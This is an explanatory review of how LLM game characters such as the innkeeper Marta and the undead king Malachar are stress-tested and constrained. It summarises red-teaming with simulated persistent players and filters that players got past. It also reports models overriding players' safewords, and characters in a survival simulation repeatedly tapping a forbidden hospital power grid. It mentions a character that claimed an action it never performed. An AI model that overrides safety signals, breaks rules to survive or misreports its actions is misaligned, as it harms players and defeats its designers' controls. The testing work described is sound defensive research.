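Fixed questions don't test how a character responds when a player persists after a refusal. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many generated inputs to find the ones that break it, by using simulated players as the inputs. One of its five test roles was Lord Malachar, an undead king in a fantasy game, who had four rules: stay menacing, stay in character, respect the player's safety signals, and avoid graphic content and real-world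 hatred.

Each test conversation works like this:

1. A planning model invents a player whose goal puts pressure on one of the rules.
2. Another model plays that player, without seeing any scores.
3. A monitor sends back messages that a real player would be unlikely to write.
4. Malachar answers, and a judge rates each rule as kept, partly broken or clearly broken.

The planner keeps a grid of four kinds of request, four styles of interaction and four rules, which makes 64 combinations. After every 30 conversations, it uses the results to choose what to try next. Each model played Malachar in 240 conversations of up to eight turns. Across all five roles, this method covered at least 89% of the grid. When the researchers instead asked a model to invent difficult users, the tests covered between 39% and 69% of the grid and found fewer types of failure.

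Under the rule about safety signals, Malachar should pause or tone the scene down if a player says the safeword "lantern", asks to stop or says they are under 18. The model should stay lightly in character where that makes sense. Qwen3-32B overrode such signals in 58% of conversations and Gemma4-31B in 62%. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly failed in the opposite way, by breaking character in 73%. Ghate and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Claude reluctant to play villains, and cite *Too Good to be Bad* in support.

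Conflicting orders in Malachar's role instruction may also have contributed. The instruction ends with "Stay in character at all times", and its rule about staying in character forbids discussing safety rules. Claude's breaks were concentrated in conversations where players tried to step outside the story, so some may have been reasonable responses. Adding a line that ranks the safeword above everything else would test this explanation.

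These percentages aren't estimates of how often Malachar would fail with ordinary players, because between 45% and 60% of each round consisted of variations on scenes that had already caused trouble. This helps find weaknesses but inflates the failure rate. The judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with each human annotator 76.1% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with one another (77.0%).

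*Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, 2026) used a more openly hostile questioner, with six strategies including emotional manipulation and challenges to authority. Mixing strategies lowered robustness scores by 0.17 to 0.20 points compared with using only one. These results are weaker evidence for games because the roles were a healthcare assistant, a customer support agent and a financial adviser, and the models were older. The scoring also relied on keywords and treated "to be honest" as a sign of abandoning the role, so Marta would lose marks for saying "To be honest, last year's ale was better."

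### A test plan for Marta

Once the developer has found a scene that causes trouble, they can find out which line is responsible. For the hooded stranger's theft, a full test of the words "and every bill paid" would go like this:

1. Fix the model version, its settings, the world state and the cast. Script the stranger's moves so that every run starts with the same theft.
2. Prepare three versions of Marta's role instruction: the original, one without "and every bill paid", and one that only renames the inn.
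3. Decide what counts as harm before the first run.
4. Run each version 300 times, and erase all new memories after each run.
5. Count actions from the game's log. Have someone who doesn't know which version they are reading judge any unclear speech.

The list of harms might look like this:

| Event | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Marta attacks the stranger | Uninstructed harm |
| Marta accuses Oswin of the theft | Uninstructed harm |
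| Hale seizes the stranger | Instructed harm, if his role tells him to arrest thieves |
| Hale seizes Oswin | Uninstructed harm |
| Marta offers the stranger an ale | No harm, but a failure to play the role |

Adding instructed and uninstructed harm together would make a guard who uses force as instructed seem faulty. Whether harm counts as instructed depends on the character's instructions, so the developer has to review the categories whenever a new version permits or forbids force.

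Suppose Marta attacks the stranger in 12 runs with the original text and in 3 without the words about bills. If the words made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the words are probably a cause. But if the version with the renamed inn also produces only 3 attacks, the developer can't yet conclude that the words about bills are responsible. A developer who tests 20 harmless lines this way should expect about one to appear to have an effect at the usual 5% threshold, so any surprising result needs a fresh set of runs.

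### What a clean result means

If Marta attacks nobody in ten runs, her true rate of attacks could still be high. When the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result can't reasonably rule out:

```
upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Independent runs without a failure | True rate could be as high as |
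|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

For large numbers of runs, dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer.

Even very low failure rates matter in a popular game. Mian and colleagues imagine a game with a million daily players who each have 50 exchanges with LLM characters, or 50 million exchanges a day. If one exchange in a million failed, there would be 50 failures every day.

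The developer also has to apply the attack rate only to the kind of event tested. The 300 runs above tested thefts, and most conversations at an inn don't involve one. If one exchange in 10,000 did, players would stage 5,000 thefts a day, and an attack rate of 1% would again mean 50 attacks. The calculation also holds only if the thefts in the game resemble the one in the test. Repeating one theft 300 times reveals little about how the character would respond to a thief who is a child or who draws a sword.

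### Groups with varied casts

Testing Marta alone can't reveal that Hale arrests whomever she accuses. To find such problems, the developer has to run characters together in different groups. Twenty characters can form 4,845 groups of four, so running each group ten times would take 48,450 runs. Testing a random sample of groups is more practical, though it can miss a bad pairing.

The formula above requires independent runs, so the characters in one town don't count as separate runs. They share the same events and read one another's words. If Flora burns down Kade's home and Kade then robs her, the theft isn't independent evidence of how often Kade steals. In a peaceful town, several characters may behave well only because nobody provoked them.

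Statisticians correct for this with a measure of how alike members of the same group are. Here r runs from 0, when the characters behave independently, to 1, when either all of them fail or none do:

```
effective runs = characters ÷ (1 + (characters per town − 1) × r)
```

Suppose a developer runs 30 towns of ten characters and sees no attacks. If r is 0, this counts as 300 runs, and the upper limit on the attack rate is 1%. If r is 0.5, it counts as about 55 runs, and the limit is about 5%. If r is 1, only the 30 towns count, and the limit is 9.5%. The developer can't estimate r without seeing any attacks, so the cautious choice is to count towns. Emergence AI published one run for each of its towns, so by that count each configuration provides a single observation.

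### Strategies written as code

Running hundreds of characters is expensive if every turn needs a call to a model. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this by having a model describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a program. The program plays the game, and developers can read it first and reject it if it looks dangerous. A program for Hale might be:

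```
def hale(last_round):
    if last_round.accused:
        return "seize", last_round.accused
    return "patrol", None
```

Anyone who reads this can see that Hale never checks who has the cash box.

Willis and colleagues used three simple games. In one, each player either keeps a token or contributes it to a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies that favoured either the group or the player, and collected 9,216 strategies written as programs. They then ran the games with groups of 4 to 256 players, taking 200 random samples for each mix of cooperative and selfish strategies.

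Group size sometimes changed the results substantially. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of strategies. In groups of 64, even entirely cooperative groups achieved only half of the possible welfare. A developer who tests four villagers therefore can't assume a crowd will behave the same way.

Code also allows exhaustive testing, which isn't possible with ordinary dialogue because nobody can list everything a player might say to Marta. The researchers checked each program against all 5,461 histories that could arise over seven rounds with three opponents.

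The method leaves out most of what makes an LLM character interesting. Players choose between two actions, can't talk, and don't know who did what. The programs respond to events, but only in ways the model wrote into them in advance, a weakness they share with behaviour trees. A model that plays Hale turn by turn might act differently from the program it wrote for him. The method is a good way to look for problems in large groups, but the developer would still have to test the character that players will meet.

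### Long runs

Ghate and colleagues end their test conversations after eight turns, and Shouqi and colleagues end theirs after ten, so neither test can find problems that appear only after hours of play. Mian and colleagues report that LLM characters routinely contradict themselves within a session, and *ArcANE* (2026) describes gradual loss of persona, even when the context is intact, as a widely reported failure.

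A developer could save the game after 10, 100 and 1,000 turns and stage the theft many times from copies of each save. If Marta rings the bell at turn 10 but attacks at turn 1,000, something in the long history has changed her behaviour. Using copies keeps the test out of her memories. But runs from one save share the same past, so the developer needs saves from several separate games.

Some changes in a character are appropriate. If thieves have robbed Marta four times, a shorter temper may be good characterisation. To distinguish this from drift, the developer can give a new instance of Marta a short summary of the robberies and stage the same theft. If the new instance stays calm, the robberies alone probably don't explain the change.

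### Trials with people

Human players can say whether Marta is funny, whether they noticed her mistakes and whether they minded, but testing with them is a poor way to find rare harms. Mian and colleagues put the typical player study at about 25 to 30 people, often university students from one place. If 30 people play one session each, a failure that occurs in one session out of 50 will go unseen more often than not.

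People are more useful as a source of new provocations. Ghate and colleagues based their scenarios for the tutor, financial adviser and job interviewer on real chatbot conversations. Those conversations included too few confrontations with villains to do the same for Malachar, so Claude Opus 4.7 wrote his 32 starting scenes and the researchers spot-checked them. A studio that has recorded its own playtests, with the players' permission, could base its scenarios on what players tried.

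## Constraining what characters can do

A developer whose tests show Marta stabbing thieves has several ways to stop her. The weakest is to rewrite her role instruction, which still leaves every decision to the language model. Stronger methods restrict her actions, check what the model writes, or hand some decisions to ordinary code. The less the model decides while the game runs, the less often a character does something nobody planned, whether good or bad. (Capping a model's activations is also possible, but only for a studio with access to the model's internals.)

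### A longer role instruction

Marta's original instruction had three lines and didn't mention theft. A longer version could set limits, rank her goals and tell her what to do when nothing else applies:

```
ROLE
You are Marta, who keeps the Grey Heron inn.
You are warm with guests. You are proud of your ale,
but you mention it only when someone wants a drink.
You want a quiet house and every bill paid.
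```

Role instructions can limit what a character does. For example, they can forbid a character from attacking, threatening or locking in anyone, and from accusing someone of a crime unless the character saw it happen. They can also allow the character to refuse to serve a guest who won't pay.

PRIORITIES
When these conflict: people's safety first,
then a quiet house, then money.

DEFAULT
If someone steals or is in danger, ring for the watch.
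In any other situation not covered here, ask a question
or do nothing.
```

If Oswin loudly refuses to pay, Marta should now let him leave, because keeping the house quiet takes priority over money. If the hooded stranger takes the cash box, she should ring the bell. She shouldn't accuse Oswin, since she didn't see him steal anything.

The default action needs the most thought, because players often do things that no designer foresaw. If Marta's default were to ring the bell, Hale would come running whenever a player did something unexpected, such as dancing on a table. Asking a question or doing nothing is a safer default. The acting prompt in *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-play in simulated story worlds, gives characters similar permission: "Caution, hesitation, refusal, waiting, or de-escalation are all acceptable" when the character would genuinely do them. The prompts in Emergence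 World instead pushed characters towards action.

Some evidence suggests that such wording helps. In the robot servant experiment, an added prompt about ethics cut DeepSeek-R1's planned violations from 36 to zero. *Talk Less, Call Right* tested more practical rules on GPT-4o-mini game characters that talk to players and call the game's functions. Under an earlier prompt, a character told a player who wanted to join a quest "Great! You are accepted" without calling any function. The new rules required the character to call the function before speaking, make at most one call per turn, and ask for clarification if several items could fit. The overall score rose from 0.519 with the baseline prompt to 0.571.

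Most of this gain came from better function calls. The conversation score rose only from 0.597 to 0.611, slightly below the 0.617 from a simpler prompt. Even with the best prompt, the model got all the arguments right only 23% of the time on the validation data, so a harness would still have to check every call. The competition didn't measure harm, so it is weak evidence that similar rules would keep Marta from using the knife.

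An explicit prohibition can fail too. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put four characters in a simulation where each used up one unit of power per turn and had to survive for 13 turns. The characters could draw on a shared battery or tap a grid that powered hospitals and homes. Their prompt described tapping the grid as forbidden and "a major ethical violation". Some of the 11 models almost never did it, but in some runs the characters tapped the grid up to 36 times, even when they had started with enough power to survive. (Four characters have at most 52 turns between them.)

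These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may obey more reliably. Mohammadi and Yavari had the harness describe a character's guilt in the character's prompt after it broke the rule, which reduced violations by up to 54%. Removing the forbidden action from the characters' options would have reduced violations to zero with any model.

Persistent players also make written limits less reliable, as with Lord Malachar's rule about the safeword. Ghate and colleagues found that failures across the roles they tested were concentrated where the role had to withhold help that a user asked for. Marta's rule about accusations is therefore probably most at risk when a player keeps asking her who took the money.

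Extra rules can also make a character duller. In *Symbolically Scaffolded Play*, ten players noticed little difference between tight and loose prompts. The study then tested a more structured version that selected relevant rules and background facts for each reply, and GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 4. The interviewer, who gives players their task, became more consistent, but the suspects' ratings fell from 3.20 to 2.75 for variety and from 3.50 to 2.85 for relevance. The paper's summary attributes most of this drop to one of the two suspects.

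*AdaMARP* (2026), a framework for role-play with several characters, similarly found that more detailed instructions tended to help the model that managed the scene but not the model that played the characters. Both results rely on model judges, but they suggest that a developer should keep Marta's instruction fairly short and put as many rules as possible in the program that runs the inn.

### Ending reply chains

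Kotoko AI's multiplayer game puts many of its rules in code. In early versions, according to Guo and colleagues, failures spread through shared rooms, so players had to either micromanage every move or give up control to behaviour that no longer felt like a game. The company's solution, which it calls bounded autonomy, limits how characters answer one another and what they can do, and gives players a way to steer them. In all the published tests, the characters ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

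A character takes a turn every 40 seconds, or sooner if something happens to it. The harness puts the player's input first, replies to other characters second, and the character's own ideas last. If several characters are waiting for an answer, the harness chooses the one with the strongest relationship to the character whose turn it is.

A single remark can still start a reply chain that takes over the room, so the harness numbers each event by its depth. A character's own action has depth 1, a reply to it has depth 2, and a reply to that has depth 3. The chance that a character answers an event at depth s is:

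```
P(s) = max(0, 1 − 0.2(s − 1))
```

Suppose Marta remarks on the weather. Oswin certainly answers, and Marta has an 80% chance of answering him.

| Depth of the event | Chance that it gets an answer | Chance that a single chain gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 40% | 48% |
| 5 | 20% | 19% |
| 6 | 0% | 4% |

The last figure is 1 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 3.84%.

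Guo and colleagues tested the rule in a party room with five characters and started every trial with the same interaction. All 20 chains ended by themselves with the rule, at a mean depth of 4.4, while all 20 without it ran to the cap of 10. Another 100 trials, which varied the pair of characters and tried a friendlier opening, gave the same result. The rule also left characters more room to act on their own ideas. Such actions made up 77% of events in the first set of trials, compared with 62% without the rule.

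The rule guarantees part of this result, since no character can answer an event at depth 6. Without the rule, characters kept answering one another until the cap in all 70 chains, which is the more informative finding. Under the rule, a single chain should reach an average depth of only 3.5. The observed average was probably higher because several characters could answer the same event, and the researchers recorded the deepest branch.

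The rule depends only on the number of replies, so nobody answers the fifth reply even if it warns that the kitchen is on fire. The rule also does little to protect Oswin. If Marta falsely accuses him at depth 1, the rule guarantees an answer, and Hale can arrest him at depth 2.

### Matching intentions to permitted actions

The second control matches the model's wording to one of 378 ready-made behaviours. Each combines an animation with any accompanying dialogue, movement or relationship changes. The harness first removes behaviours that contradict the character's mood, such as angry ones for a happy character. It then scores the rest by how close they are in meaning to the model's wording, using vectors as Smallville's harness did for memories. For an action towards another character, it finds one behaviour with dialogue and one gesture to accompany it.

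| Kind of behaviour | Number available | Phrases tested | Closest match was reasonable | Reasonable match among the closest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dialogue | 258 | 45 | 87% | 96% |
| Performed alone | 30 | 25 | 84% | 84% |
| Gesture towards someone | 90 | 30 | 63% | 77% |

Guo and colleagues wrote the test phrases themselves, knowing which behaviours were available, and say the results may be optimistic. One person judged the matches, sometimes leniently. In the published examples, "express that I agree with what they said" counts as a good match for "Express disagreement/disapproval". Treating that as an error would lower accuracy for behaviours with dialogue to 84%.

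The errors among gestures are the most worrying. A warm smile matched an intimate gesture, a gentle pat on the shoulder matched touching someone's neck, and taking a photo matched the sexually explicit behaviour. The harness runs a safe default if the best match scores below about 0.3, but the photo match scored 0.636. The correct match for reading a book quietly scored 0.634, so no single threshold could block the photo match and allow the book match. Of the four impossible requests that failed, including flying and breathing fire, only teleporting scored low enough to trigger the default.

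Accuracy fell from 63% to 53% when the researchers removed the 20 most explicit gestures. Some of these gestures involved grabbing someone and had been the best available match for "push them away forcefully". The harness replaced them with milder intimate gestures that fitted even less well.

The difference is only three phrases out of 30, but the problem is likely to recur, because a harness that has to pick the nearest behaviour will pick the next nearest if that one is deleted. This game also needed ordinary gestures, such as a firm push, to replace the deleted behaviours.

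Guo and colleagues argue that errors in gestures disrupt the game less because dialogue carries most of the meaning. That may be true of a misplaced smile, but an unwanted caress could still disrupt the game for the player whose character receives it. Marta's harness avoids the matching problem by accepting only exact names from a short list, so she can do far fewer things.

### Whispering to a character

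A player's whisper, such as "compliment their recent achievement", is only guidance, so the character can still decide how to express it. Guo and colleagues tested 30 whispers, and 26 led to behaviour in the intended direction, five of them only partly. All 20 whispers about another character worked at least partly, compared with 6 of 10 about actions the character should do alone. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to the small number of solo behaviours available. When a player whispered that a character should teleport, for example, the closest available behaviour was a jump.

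They also replaced five whispers with opposite ones and left the rest of the scene unchanged. The characters followed the new direction every time, which is good evidence that the whispers caused the change.

Before these tests, the researchers interviewed two long-term players. One found the character "inauthentic" when it said things the player wouldn't say. The other called it "my child" and wanted its personality to stay the same. A whisper suits such players because they can correct a character without dictating every line, but it could also let a malicious player use a character against somebody else. Guo and colleagues report no test with hostile players, although the characters in a room belong to different people.

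### Leaving less to the model

Other designs check the model's output or limit when the model runs.

| Constraint | What it prevents | Cost in freedom or delay | Tested against hostile players? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role instruction | Nothing for certain, though it can make bad behaviour rarer | Long rules can make a character dull | Yes, with simulated players, and limits often failed |
| Kotoko AI's controls | Endless reply chains and actions missing from the game | Slower reactions and unanswered remarks | No test reported |
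| Runtime filters | Whatever the filter recognises | Extra delay and wrongly blocked lines | Players got past Darth Vader's on his first morning |
| Central hub (CASCADE) | Players talking a character into an action | Characters can't act on what players tell them | No, though its designer argues that it would resist them |
| Approved dialogue | Lines that nobody has reviewed | No free conversation | No test reported |

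A runtime filter is a guardrail that checks text before it reaches the model or the player. In *CriticaLLM* (2026), one language model runs a simplified version of Dungeons and Dragons for a group, and a second model checks what the players type. The second model is meant to stop a player from tricking the first into breaking the rules and spoiling the game for everyone else. An input filter like this wouldn't keep Marta from stabbing the thief, because "I pick up the cash box" is a legitimate move and the harm comes from her response.

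Filtering the response takes longer because the filter has to wait for the model's answer and process more data, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security for AI agents. Filters that use large models generally handle a wider range of attacks than those that use small ones, but add more delay. Games can tolerate little delay. Mian and colleagues found that characters running on large cloud-hosted models took 2.6 to 15 seconds to respond, and in the slowest case 40% of participants complained about the delay.

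Some checks don't need a language model. Marta's harness could apply this rule:

```
if action.name == "attack" and not action.target.is_attacking:
    action = ring_bell()
```

This check takes almost no time, and a player can't override it through dialogue. It works only if the world state records who is attacking. It would also stop Marta from hitting a kidnapper who had already tied up a guest. Speech is harder to check this way, because a false accusation may contain no forbidden words.

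### A hub that directs the town

*CASCADE* (Xu, 2026) makes most decisions about actions without a language model. One program tracks conditions in the world, such as water scarcity. If scarcity passes a threshold, the program checks that a drought makes sense, since one shouldn't begin in the rainy season, and then declares it. A central hub turns the drought into orders for groups of NPCs, such as adjusting prices for merchants and rationing water for guards. Each NPC uses a formula to weigh its orders against its traits, needs and risks. A language model writes an NPC's dialogue only when a player talks to that NPC, although the first program may also use a model to decide on large events.

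In a test town of ten NPCs, a merchant labelled "Greedy" raised the price of water by 30%, while one labelled "Generous" offered it cheaply to the poor. A guard labelled "Lazy" skipped his patrols. These results are weak evidence of emergent behaviour because the labels almost determine them. But they suggest that designers get roughly the behaviour they specify, which is the system's main purpose. Xu also claims that the design greatly reduces the cost of generating text, but the paper gives no figures.

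Xu argues that hostile players can't trick these NPCs into destructive actions because the dialogue never affects the formula. The argument is convincing as long as developers keep the dialogue and the formula separate, but Xu didn't test it. The separation doesn't make speech any safer, so a character like Vader could still swear. An NPC could also promise a player free water and then charge full price.

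The hub restricts emergent behaviour because orders go in only one direction. If the NPCs riot over water, the riot doesn't change the conditions that the first program tracks, so the mayor never receives an order to respond. Xu plans to let local events like this influence the wider world in a later version.

### Dialogue approved before release

The strictest method keeps the language model out of the running game. Mian and colleagues describe BPST, a system in which a model writes each branch of a conversation in several emotional tones before launch. During play, a simpler algorithm takes less than a second to pick an approved version based on how the conversation is going. A player can't make a character say anything outside the approved lines. A hostile player could at most trigger one at a bad moment, though Mian and colleagues don't mention testing this.

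Players give up a lot of freedom in return. For example, they couldn't have invented Zhao Dali's child, because no writer would have prepared his answers. Developers also have to review every line. In *Ontologically Faithful Generation of Non-Player Character Dialogues* (2022), which used now-outdated models, a model drafted ten rounds of dialogue with three possible lines in each. The program continued from one randomly chosen line per round, so developers received a manageable draft of 31 lines, including the opening. If every line had led to three more, ten rounds would have produced 88,573 lines.

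### How much control is too much

Mian and colleagues analysed 42 papers, 23 of which describe the conflict between control and emergent behaviour as an open problem. Scripts keep characters consistent but prevent them from surprising anyone, while characters with few constraints are hard to predict. One of the studies they cite found that the best balance depends on the type of player. A studio may therefore want to constrain characters less for players who enjoy experimenting than for those who mainly want to finish a quest.

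The choice of model also limits characters in ways that a studio can't easily change. *Towards a Holodeck-style Simulation Game* (2023) describes NPCs that were rarely rude or rebellious because of the model's safety training. This made the game suitable for all audiences but made the characters less believable.

Newer models still differ in how well they play unpleasant roles. In *Too Good to be Bad*, GLM-4.6 was the best at playing villains, but it ranked only tenth for general conversation. The best general chatbot may therefore not be a studio's best choice for such a role.

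### Permitted actions that still do harm

Marta could still cause harm if `attack` were taken off her list of actions. Ringing the bell is a sensible response to theft, but if she rings it and names Oswin, Hale may arrest an innocent guest. Giving someone the bread knife is fine at supper but dangerous during a fight. In Emergence World, the designers had supplied arson as a tool, so a check against the action set would have allowed every fire.

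A harness can attach conditions to such actions. For example, it could let Hale arrest people only if the world state shows that they are holding stolen goods. He would then never arrest the wrong person, but players would never get to prove that an arrested man was innocent, which might have been the best part of the game.

A less restrictive rule would let Hale make the mistake but limit the consequences. He could hold Oswin only until morning and couldn't injure him or take his belongings. The world state would record where the cash box really was, so a player who found it could get Oswin released.
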